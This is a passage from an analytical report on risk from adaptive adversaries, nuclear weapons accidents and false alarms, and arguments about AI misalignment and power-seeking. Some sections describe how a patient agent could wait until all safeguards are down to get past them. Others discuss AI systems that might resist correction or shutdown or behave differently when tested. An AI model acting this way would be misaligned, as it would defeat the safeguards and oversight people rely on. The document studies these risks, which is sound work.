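If the attacker turns out to be unable to do research, however, splitting will have led to 60,000 more expected deaths. A defender who assigns a probability to the attacker being able to research B, and ignores the possibility of research on A, should split only if that probability is above 62.5%. Robust optimisation is useful when nobody has good grounds for such a number, but it does not account for the possibility that the worst case is very unlikely.

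Brown and Cox also suggest that well-informed attackers may be less of a threat. If the attacker can research both plans, there is a 28% chance that he finds neither will work and does nothing. They describe this as the lowest-risk case for the defender, but that is true only if risk means the number of attacks. Every attack he launches will succeed, so without defences the expected death toll is 720,000, compared with 600,000 for an attacker who does no research.

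### When past attacks point the wrong way

Records of past attacks could mislead a defender who relies on them to avoid this guesswork. Brown and Cox invented a record of 2,111 attacks to show how. In the combined figures, attack A succeeds about four times as often as attack B. The attackers know that some of them are elite and others are ordinary, but the defender does not.

| Attackers | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
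|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Both groups succeed more often with B. Attack A looks more dangerous in the combined figures only because the elite attackers nearly always used it. If the defender paid to strengthen the defences against A and everyone switched to B, each group's success rate would roughly double. The overall rate would rise from 29% to 49%, assuming each group still succeeded with B as often as before.

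Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it can occur without an adversary. A hospital that takes the sickest patients may have a higher death rate than a worse hospital. The move from A to B after the defences change, however, requires an adaptive hazard. Brown and Cox's record is more lopsided than most real ones would be, and the 91% is based on eleven attacks. Their point still holds for any record of an adaptive hazard. Such a record shows how often attacks succeeded given the attackers' past choices, and a new defence may change those choices.

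### Waiting for a bad day

Brown and Cox also consider an attacker whose chance of success varies from day to day and who attacks only when it reaches some threshold. A patient attacker sets the threshold high and waits. The formula includes the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, but that probability depends on the attacker's patience, which the formula omits. The defender's estimate might also influence the threshold. If an attacker took a published estimate of vulnerability as an upper limit and decided to strike when his chance of success reached half that level, the estimate would be twice the chance that triggered the attack.

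The following invented example shows how much patience can matter. A dangerous system has three safeguards, and any one of them is enough to prevent harm. Each fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, all three are down together on one day in a million:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

Real safeguards often share something, such as a power supply or a maintenance crew. Suppose a shared fault also disables all three on one day in 1,000. The chance that they are all down on a given day is now about 0.001, almost all of it from the shared fault. An event that occurs on a random day, such as a fire, will get through about 1 time in 1,000.

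A hazard that can monitor the safeguards can wait until all three are down instead of acting on an arbitrary day. The wait averages 999 days, or a little under three years, and there is about a 31% chance that it ends within the first year. A hazard that can see only one of the three safeguards is still much more likely to succeed if it acts when that one is down, because the cause is sometimes the shared fault, which disables all three.

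| When the hazard strikes | Average wait | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| On an arbitrary day | None | 0.1% |
| When it sees one particular safeguard down | 91 days | 9% |
| When it sees all three down | 999 days | Nearly 100% |

An assessor should separate the effect of the shared fault from the effect of the hazard's patience. The shared fault makes the safeguards a thousand times weaker against any hazard, and conventional risk assessment can deal with that if somebody thinks to look for the fault. A fire that breaks out once a year will then get past the safeguards about once in 1,000 years. A patient hazard will get past them in less than three years because it can test them every day.

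The shared fault also makes more practical difference when the hazard is patient. Without the fault, a patient hazard would have to wait a million days, or over 2,700 years. Removing the fault would therefore help much more than adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness. Hiding which safeguards were working would also help, because the hazard would then have to strike on an arbitrary day.

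Waiting in this sense doesn't quite require agency. Pressurised gas in a tank also escapes on the first day that all its barriers fail, because it presses on them constantly. But it presses on each barrier whether or not the others are working, so an inspector may find a small leak in one before the rest fail. A hazard that watches the barriers and holds off until they all fail may leave no failed attempts to investigate.

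### Do analysts have to give up on probabilities?

Ezell and colleagues did not deny that terrorists adapt, but replied that analysts can estimate probabilities from the existing defences and from what intelligence agencies know about terrorists' motives and abilities. When the government adds a defence, the analysts should estimate the probabilities again. Ezell and colleagues suggested showing decision-makers both the old and the new estimates, because it is almost impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence and changed their plans.

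They also pointed out that governments already act on judgements about what adversaries will do, and that expressing these judgements in words can be worse than using numbers. In 1951 US intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour. The State Department took the phrase to mean much lower odds, and when Kent asked the other officials who had written it what they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Numbers would at least have revealed the disagreement. Experts who can't give an absolute probability may still be able to say which of two attacks is more likely, for example by comparing how difficult each would be.

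This is a good argument for using numbers, but estimates revised after a defence is in place come too late to help anyone choose it. A government deciding between two defences needs to know beforehand how an attacker would respond to each. Analysts who work that out are modelling the attacker's decisions, which is most of what their critics asked for.

Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, objected that Brown and Cox's counterexamples were toy problems that might not scale up to real ones, and that intelligence analysts already take account of what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, and that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. They also criticised the record of expert prediction. A US military project to forecast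 political crises had set a target of 80% accuracy, but an evaluation found that crude models could come close to this by relying largely on what had happened before. Such models would miss the start and end of every conflict.

Brown and Cox are right that a counterexample can disprove a general claim, but it doesn't show how often the conventional method goes wrong, or that the alternatives do better in practice. The National Research Council noted in 2010 that fully game-theoretic methods weren't yet ready for problems of realistic complexity. Brown and Cox's own solution to the two-attack problem also uses probabilities, including a 60% chance that the attacker's research will favour B. They accept that a decision tree could represent what the attacker will learn. They object when analysts leave that branch out and ask experts for the probability of an attack as though it were a fixed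 property of the world.

*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) proposes a model in which the defender acts first, the attacker then makes his choices, and the defender responds to the attack. The model treats the attacker's choices as decisions in pursuit of his goals, and uses probabilities for whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. According to Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, Parnell thought that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards might underestimate the risk, but he and his co-authors still saw "an important role" for probabilistic methods in assessing adversaries' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of attacks. Their model calculates the probability of an attack instead of taking it from experts at the start. The other two terms of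 the formula, vulnerability and consequences, can still come from engineering and medicine.

Many such models assume too much about the attacker. The standard game-theoretic version assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, which terrorists and governments both try to conceal. Rios and Rios Insua drop this assumption in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. In their approach, the defender assigns probabilities to the aims and beliefs the attacker might have. For each combination, the defender works out which choice would best serve the attacker's aims, given his beliefs, and assumes he will make it. If the combinations that lead him to attack have a total probability of 40%, the defender takes 40% as the probability of an attack.

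One of Rios and Rios Insua's examples concerns putting undercover marshals on flights. The defender estimates that a hijacking would succeed 10% of the time with marshals and 80% without, but marshals are costly. Based on how the defender rates each outcome from 0 to 100, marshals are worth having only if the chance of an attempted hijacking is above about 31%. To estimate that chance, the defender has to consider two classes of terrorist, what each wants, how likely each thinks a hijacking is to succeed, and whether each expects marshals to be on board. A terrorist's expectations depend in turn on how he thinks the defender reasons about him. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information to put in, and then test whether the recommendation changes under different guesses about what is still unknown.

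The method still requires guesswork, but it breaks one hard guess into several that people may be able to discuss separately. Merrick and Parnell (2011) reached a similar conclusion in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* after trying several techniques on one problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found it hard to judge directly how likely each attack was, particularly once the attacker adapted. The adversarial methods made it easier to see how the risk would shift when the defender changed something.

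### What carries over to machines

This literature is about people who want to kill other people, but little of its mathematics depends on that. Brown and Cox distinguish terrorists from "systems that do not perform their own risk research", and a machine could do such research without being malicious or conscious. In the example of the three safeguards, the hazard has to detect when they are down and act only then, which a simple program could do. In the two-attack example, the attacker has to find out whether one plan will work and switch to another if it won't. An AI agent does the same thing during an ordinary task when it tests a command before relying on it and tries a different one if the test fails.

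Golany's strategist is a partial exception. The rule about protecting the worst-exposed site assumes an opponent who gains what the defender loses. An AI agent looking for a way around a safeguard would probably take the route that best suited its task, which might not be the most harmful one. A defender who equalised the two sites would still be sure of losing no more than 66.7, however the site was chosen, but this precaution may be excessive against a machine that is not trying to cause harm. Adversarial risk analysis fits better because it allows the assessor to be unsure of the other side's goals.

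Assessors of AI also have an advantage over terrorism analysts, because a laboratory can test copies of the same agent against a proposed defence a thousand times. It could then estimate how often the agent gets around each safeguard before deciding which to install. The estimate would be accurate only to the extent that the agent behaved in use as it had in the trials, and Carlsmith was concerned that a capable system might have reason to behave differently when it recognised a test.

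## Does harm from nuclear weapons depend on a human decision?

A nuclear warhead on its own selects no actions, as the strong thesis assumes, but it belongs to a larger system. That system includes satellites and radars that watch for an attack, officers who interpret the signals, checklists that crews follow, and rival states with systems of their own. Some parts run automatically and others rely on human reasoning. A warhead might therefore explode because somebody chose to detonate it, because somebody was misled, or because something broke.

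In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, how likely a nuclear detonation was by each of these routes before 2030, excluding weapons tests. In a deliberate detonation, a state attacks on the basis of accurate information. In an inadvertent one, a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and retaliates. In an accidental one, safeguards or procedures fail and a weapon explodes without any direction from the country's leaders.

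| Type of detonation | Experts' median probability by 2030 | Superforecasters' median probability by 2030 | Experts' median change in catastrophe risk | Superforecasters' median change in catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1.0% | 0.5% | × 4 | × 6.7 |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 0.1% | × 3 | × 3 |
| Accidental | 1.0% | 0.05% | None | None |

The last two columns show how much respondents would change their estimates of the probability of a nuclear catastrophe (more than 10 million deaths) by 2045 if they knew that such a detonation would happen.

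The experts thought a detonation by mistake or by accident was about as likely as one by informed choice. The superforecasters thought informed choice was five times as likely a cause as a mistake and ten times as likely as an accident. Opinions varied widely within both groups. The middle half of the experts' answers on accidents ran from 0.01% to 10%, so the survey can't establish which route matters most. The median respondent in each group did not think an accidental explosion would make a catastrophe more likely, and about 15% thought it would make one less likely, because the shock might push governments to act. An accident could destroy a city without anyone deciding to do so, but it would lead to war only if people responded badly.

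### The Goldsboro accident

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Both were set to "safe". The break-up pulled out safing pins that normally stay in place until someone arms the bomb, and this started the fuzing sequence in both, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), which uses declassified reports from Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

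The first bomb landed almost intact. It did not explode because its arm/safe switch, which the crew controlled from the aircraft, was still on "safe". The second fell without a working parachute, so a timer never started its high-voltage battery. Hitting the ground turned the indicator on the second bomb's arm/safe switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts needed to detonate the bomb. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary at the time, said a few years later that only the failure of two wires to cross had prevented a nuclear explosion.

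In 1958 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation negligible, partly because four separate control mechanisms had to operate before a bomb could go off. But at Goldsboro a single crash triggered several parts of the arming process at once. This was a shared fault, like the one in the earlier example of three safeguards.

Engineers had already begun to remove the cords that pulled out the pins before the Goldsboro accident, and afterward Sandia's analysts urged them to hurry. Once the cords were gone, a bomb in a similar crash would not look for another way to arm. Goldsboro therefore counts against the claim that nuclear harm needs a human decision, but an agent may still be harder to guard against because it could adapt to such a fix.

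No accident has yet caused a nuclear explosion. But crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive material, and the United States had to carry out major clean-ups at both sites.

### Always ready, never by mistake

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the political scientist Scott Sagan described the task of a nuclear force as an "always-never dilemma". The force must always be ready to launch at a moment's notice, but must never launch by accident or without authority. Sagan thought it effectively impossible to meet both requirements, because many measures that help meet one make the other harder to meet.

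Early US bombs were visibly safe because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the explosives until they armed the weapon. In the late 1950s the United States introduced bombs with the nuclear material sealed inside. These could be readied faster, but their safety depended on switches and pins. A 1959 Sandia study, apparently by the physicist Carl Carlson, concluded that safety had become "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", since a perfectly safe weapon would not be useful.

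Carlson worried about crashes, but he also listed dangers from people, including sabotage, psychotic impulses and an "overzealous" officer. He discussed possible precautions, including a lock on the arming switch and a "war-peace" switch behind glass, like a fire alarm. The bomber force already had a two-man rule, which prevents one person from acting alone. From the 1960s the United States also fitted many weapons with permissive action links, locks that block arming until someone enters a code held by higher command.

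A coded lock on a nuclear weapon has to withstand a person who may have studied it and can try again, whereas a pin that keeps the bomb safe in a crash only has to withstand the crash. So the engineers had to plan for an adversary, in this case one of their own colleagues, even though the weapon could not act on its own. They also had to make sure the lock would open during a war, when the people with the codes might be dead.

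### False warnings and the people who doubted them

Someone who launches nuclear weapons on a false warning still makes a decision, but in response to an attack that isn't happening. On 9 November 1979, a Soviet missile attack simulated by test software somehow appeared on the live displays of NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

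Seven months later a computer chip that cost less than 50 cents began to put 2s in place of 0s in NORAD's messages about how many missiles were on their way. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the events of 3 June 1980:

- At 2:25 a.m. a display at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers, showed two missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200.
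- At 2:27 a duty officer ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines.
- At 2:28 NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews soon shut the engines down.
- At 2:31 the display showed 2,020 missiles from land.
- At 2:49 an officer at the Pentagon raised the alert to a level that could involve the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, although a Senate report later found that every command post already thought the data false.
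- At 2:51 an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.
- At 2:57 the officers ended the conference, 32 minutes after the first false reading.

Three days later NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault when it recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter to expect more false alerts, but assured him that the people reading the data would prevent any irreversible action. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* gives less reason to rely on them. The officers could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack, yet they still gave weight to a screen of changing numbers because their procedures assumed that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute. Their checklists also had no entry for what to do when they didn't trust a machine.

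The best-known case of someone distrusting a nuclear warning system came in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches with "highest" confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He apparently reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, a judgment the satellite system could not make.

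Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but popular accounts that credit him with saving the world probably exaggerate. He didn't control any missiles. The alarm went automatically to higher levels of command, where at least three more sets of officers would have assessed it. Soviet plans then called for retaliation only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory.

In both countries, people could compare the alarm with something outside the faulty system, either another sensor or their sense of how an enemy would behave. This supports Harari's view that a human decision is a safeguard, and that a machine that chose and carried out its own response would remove it. How much protection would be lost depends on how often people recognize false alarms. Removing an officer who would wrongly confirm one false alarm in ten would make false alarms ten times as dangerous, while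 removing one who would wrongly confirm nine in ten would make them only about 11% more dangerous.

Frequent false alarms can also weaken this safeguard. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 incident that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. The National Academies committee gives an extreme example of complacency from 2012, when an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three alarmed fences at a site in Tennessee and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of bombs. The site had combined a new alarm system with its old one to save money, and this produced about ten times as many false alarms as before.

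### Are accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and they are "tightly coupled", meaning that one event leads straight to the next with little time for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. NORAD's messages are a good example. Engineers had designed the system to send a missile count constantly, normally zero, to check the circuits, and this gave the bad chip a count to corrupt.

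In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan applied Perrow's theory to the US nuclear force and added that organisations have reasons not to learn. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, defence officials blamed cheap chips or individual mistakes instead of the system's design, and persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

Other researchers, who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, were more hopeful. They found organisations that ran dangerous operations with very few accidents, and credited backup systems, constant training, a habit of reporting errors and leaders who prioritised safety. The nuclear record offers some support for this view. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not during the June 1980 alarms, after which it changed the format of its messages.

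Sagan's side can point to the bomber crews who started their engines on 6 June because of a fault that NORAD already knew about. It can also point to a mid-1970s review in which Sandia's experts could not work out how unsafe some weapons would be in a fire or crash. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that, since no accidental detonation had happened, they could order more studies and improve the weapons gradually.

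But the absence of an accidental nuclear explosion so far is weak evidence for either side. In the late 1960s, the US set a safety limit of a one-in-a-million chance of accidental detonation a year, for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. If the true chance had been one in 100 every year since 1945, the chance of no accidental detonation by now would be about 44%. If it had been one in a million, the chance would be almost 100%. So a record with no accidental detonation is little more than twice as likely at the official limit as at a rate 10,000 times higher.

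### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

A Soviet system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", has come closest to automating nuclear launch. Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike might kill them before they could order retaliation. Horowitz and colleagues pieced together how Perimeter was supposed to work, largely from interviews with former Soviet officials. Commanders would switch it on during a crisis. Sensors for light, radiation, seismic shock and pressure would then watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If no order to stop arrived within a set period, between about 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who could send up rockets that would transmit launch codes to missiles across the country.

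On this account, people made both the first and last decisions, though the last would fall to junior officers who had lost contact with all their superiors. Other accounts conflict with this one. Some former officials said that the Soviet Union had studied or developed such a system but never put it into service. Several others said it was active, but were unclear about how much of it was automatic. RAND, a US research institute, describes the system as allowing a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. It lists a false indication from the system as one of three main routes to an accidental war between the United States and Russia. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* cites a report by the Russian news agency Interfax that Perimeter has been modernised. Nobody has published enough to show whether a launch by the system still requires a human decision.

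The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, even though knowledge of the system might have discouraged an attack. Former officers explained that it was meant to influence their own leaders. A leader who was sure of retaliation could wait for a doubtful warning to be confirmed instead of launching at once. Perimeter may therefore have made Soviet leaders less likely to launch on a false warning, while adding a new way for a malfunction to start a war.

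Even a fully automatic Perimeter would have had little agency in the sense used in this report, because it would have followed fixed rules. An earthquake and a broken cable might have met some of its conditions, but it would not have acted to stop anyone from switching it off.

### Opponents inside the estimate

The National Academies committee considers nuclear risk fundamentally different from earthquake risk because the decisions of people and governments affect it so directly. Nuclear risk is therefore not necessarily simpler to assess than the risk from a system that reasons, even though a warhead doesn't reason. Experts disagree about whether building more weapons or missile defences raises or lowers the risk. A government may build missile defences to protect itself, but its rival may see them as preparation for a first strike and respond by building more missiles.

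Even the rate and consequences of accidents depend on opponents. The United States kept part of its bomber force armed and ready at all times because it feared a surprise attack, and this readiness made accidents like Goldsboro possible. In March 2022 a malfunction during maintenance launched an Indian missile into Pakistan. Nobody in India had chosen to fire it, but whether it started a war was up to people in Pakistan, who did not retaliate. Critics of the terrorism formula objected that an adversary's choices depend on the defences, and the same objection applies to a nuclear arsenal.

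Analysts estimating the overall risk have almost no direct evidence apart from the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The National Academies committee reviewed several substitutes. Near misses can reveal weaknesses, but people interpret them very differently. One analyst may think engineers have fixed the cause, while another thinks the same bad assumptions remain. War games can explore when a government might use nuclear weapons, but each game follows one of many possible paths and does not give a probability.

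That leaves expert judgement, which has known biases. In one study, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time. The true value fell outside the range 41% of the time, and 23% of the time after a round of feedback. People also tend to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. This is a particular problem with nuclear war, because people usually think about it by imagining step by step how it might begin.

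The committee made no estimate of its own, but Williams and colleagues collected estimates and compared them with earlier surveys that had asked about different events.

| Year | Who answered | Event | Median estimate | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat within 50 years | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005 | 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
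| 2022 | 12 experts on catastrophic risk | Nuclear weapons cut the world's population by at least 10% by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 2024 | 110 nuclear experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | About 0.24% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | About 0.05% |

The 2024 survey was much more thorough than a typical poll, with the median participant spending nine hours on it and writing about 4,200 words of explanation. The answers still varied widely. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. Few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the possible wars would begin.

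Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were soon known, and nobody can check whether they are equally good at this one. The failed forecast of 2005 doesn't prove much either, because even if its 20% estimate was right, there was an 80% chance of no attack.

The committee concluded that estimating how much a particular measure would change the risk may be more useful than estimating the total risk. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' study thought that a secure network for communication between leaders in a crisis would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%, and that regular reviews of safeguards against accidental or mistaken use would cut it by 20%. A government could act on these estimates without knowing whether the total risk was 1% or 5%, although the estimates are still guesses about how rivals would behave.

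### Would a state let AI decide?

In 2026 people disagreed about whether AI might take over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which has so far belonged to humans. In a King's College London study that put language models in charge during simulated international crises, the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) replied that such simulations assume the least likely step, that a government would give a model this power or follow its advice blindly.

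It gave several reasons. Opponents could try to fool the system with manipulated data, and there is no data from past nuclear wars to train it on. A US defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop, and in late 2024 presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. Armed forces want AI to find and hit moving targets quickly, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. Above all, political leaders dislike giving up their most important decision.

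That last reason is weaker than it looks, because leaders who expect to be killed in a first strike might prefer delegation to no retaliation. The Soviet Union seems to have reasoned this way about Perimeter. Horowitz and colleagues predict that the less secure a state feels about its ability to retaliate, the more automation it will accept. But by most accounts the Soviet Union still kept people in the bunker, so Perimeter is a better precedent for delegating to junior officers than to machines.

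AI Frontiers argues that AI will make people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, deception and error, and shorter decision times. There is a Cold War precedent for the risk from error. Soviet intelligence built a computer program called VRYAN to warn leaders when they would need to strike first. Officers tended to feed it information that fitted what the leaders already believed, and its assessments then made the leaders more afraid. VRYAN could not launch weapons, and leaders could follow its advice without going against their own judgement, because its assessments matched their beliefs.

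According to AI Frontiers, leaders traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, but missiles that use AI to manoeuvre around sensors could cut this to less than ten. Warnings this short have occurred before. On 3 October 1979 the Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning to report a missile from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The newer missiles could make such deadlines common in attacks that would once have allowed half an hour.

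A law that requires a human decision does not give that person more time to make it. In June 1980 NORAD needed three minutes to report that its sensors had detected nothing, and the officers needed another 29 minutes to end the alert, which was caused by a fault that put the wrong digits on a screen. If an AI system had produced a detailed and plausible assessment of an attack, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because its staff might not have known how the system reached its conclusion either.

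## Do AI systems pursue outcomes that nobody chose?

An AI system can do unwanted harm by breaking down, as NORAD's faulty chip did, but the no-decision claim requires the system to select the harmful action itself. The question is therefore partly about capability (what a system can do if someone uses it or it tries) but mostly about propensity (what it tends to do when it can choose).

Carlsmith uses the term "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. He compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. Misaligned behaviour need not involve seeking power. In one of his examples, an AI system that should supply electricity to two towns supplies only one of them during certain storms, but doesn't try to stop engineers from taking it off the grid.

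### From planning to power

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that combine advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness. He counts a system's capabilities as advanced if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computers or tried to stop people from turning it off.

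Power would help an AI system achieve almost any objective, so systems with very different final goals would converge on the same means. This idea is called instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of these means includes staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. OpenAI saw a simple version when it trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learned to take the movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place before the seekers could use them.

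The same reasoning explains why a system might resist correction, even if it has no fear of death. If its objective is to finish a project, being switched off or given a different objective makes the project less likely to be finished. Swoboda and colleagues point out that people would usually try to correct a system after discovering that they had given it the wrong goal, and that the system would then have a reason to stop them.

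One way developers could give a system the wrong goal is by training it on a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what they want. Developers often do this. In one boat-racing game, they rewarded an AI for hitting blocks along the course, and it learned to go in circles, hitting the same few blocks. Carlsmith expects advanced systems to understand what people want, since understanding people is useful for almost anything, but getting the systems to pursue it would still be difficult.

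In April 2021 he divided the argument into six premises about what would happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
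| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, destroying most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith called his figures subjective and unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

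The table is more useful for showing where people disagree than for settling who is right. For example, someone who thinks in 2026 that AI companies are already building such systems, or soon will be, can set the first two premises to 100%, which raises the total to about 10% if nothing else changes. Someone who thinks it will be fairly easy to train systems not to seek power might lower the third premise from 40% to 4%, which would divide the total by ten. Multiplying many premises can also make the total too low, because people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they assign probabilities to the later ones.

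Carlsmith also warned that most of the people he discussed these issues with were already worried about them. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he acknowledged that a salary and shares in the company could distort his views, although he thought he was considerably more worried about misalignment than most of its staff.

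### Useful does not mean sought

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument goes wrong when it moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives his own attitude to money as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. (*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* makes a similar distinction, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow.)

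Even an agent that seeks power may not seek very much. Thorstad, for example, hopes to receive his salary every month, but few people who want a salary also want to rule the world. Carlsmith's conclusion requires a system to want power so much, or care so little about people, that it would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but far from willing to do that.

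Thorstad accepts that training produces odd goals in simple systems. One program, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. But he doubts that a system with a broad understanding of human life would make errors like this on a catastrophic scale. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would do this. The reply was no, on the grounds that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering.

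This shows that the model could recognise the objection to the plan, which earlier systems could not. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do partway through a long task if only the harmful route were left, because a model, like a person, may recognise that an action is wrong and still take it.

Other writers have tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. The best-known theorems are by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who in 2021 studied agents that move between states and collect a reward in each. They showed that, for most ways of distributing the rewards, an agent does better by keeping more states within reach. An agent that shuts down can reach only one state, so most agents in the model avoid shutting down.

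In a simple invented example, an agent must either shut down permanently or enter a room where it can settle in any of three places. Its reward depends only on where it ends up, and each of the four outcomes has a different reward. If we assign the four rewards to the outcomes in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest one in a quarter of the cases. An agent that seeks the highest reward will therefore avoid shutdown in the other three quarters.

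Thorstad replies by adding another destination, which he calls Dreamland. It contains many harmless states, such as counting sheep, and agents that enter can never leave. If Dreamland has 12 states, there are now 16 possible endings, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland 75% of the time. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there, and the danger would be easy to remove. If a sensible agent would instead see all these states as much the same, then the number of states doesn't predict what it will do. That is also a problem for the argument about shutdown, which depended on counting states.

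Thorstad has another objection to the shuffling. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffled the values he gives to these four outcomes, most of the results would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he narrowly avoided becoming one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Developers do not choose an AI system's goals at random either.

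The theorem shows only that few agents with arbitrary goals would choose shutdown.

 

How far the results of training differ from chance is an empirical question, and Thorstad's confidence that training will instil decent values needs evidence as much as Carlsmith's worry does.

### When would seeking power be worth it?

Carlsmith anticipated part of this objection. Most people don't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the effort is rarely worth it, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People seek more power when it is easier to get, and many kinds of power might be easy for a very capable AI system to get.

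In an essay of February 2025 he conceded more. Carlsmith wrote that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. Having some reason to seek power isn't enough, because the reasons in favour have to outweigh all the reasons against. He now listed what a system would weigh:

- how satisfied it would be if it behaved;
- how much it wants what the power would bring;
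- how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get the power;
- how likely it is to fail, and how bad failure would be.

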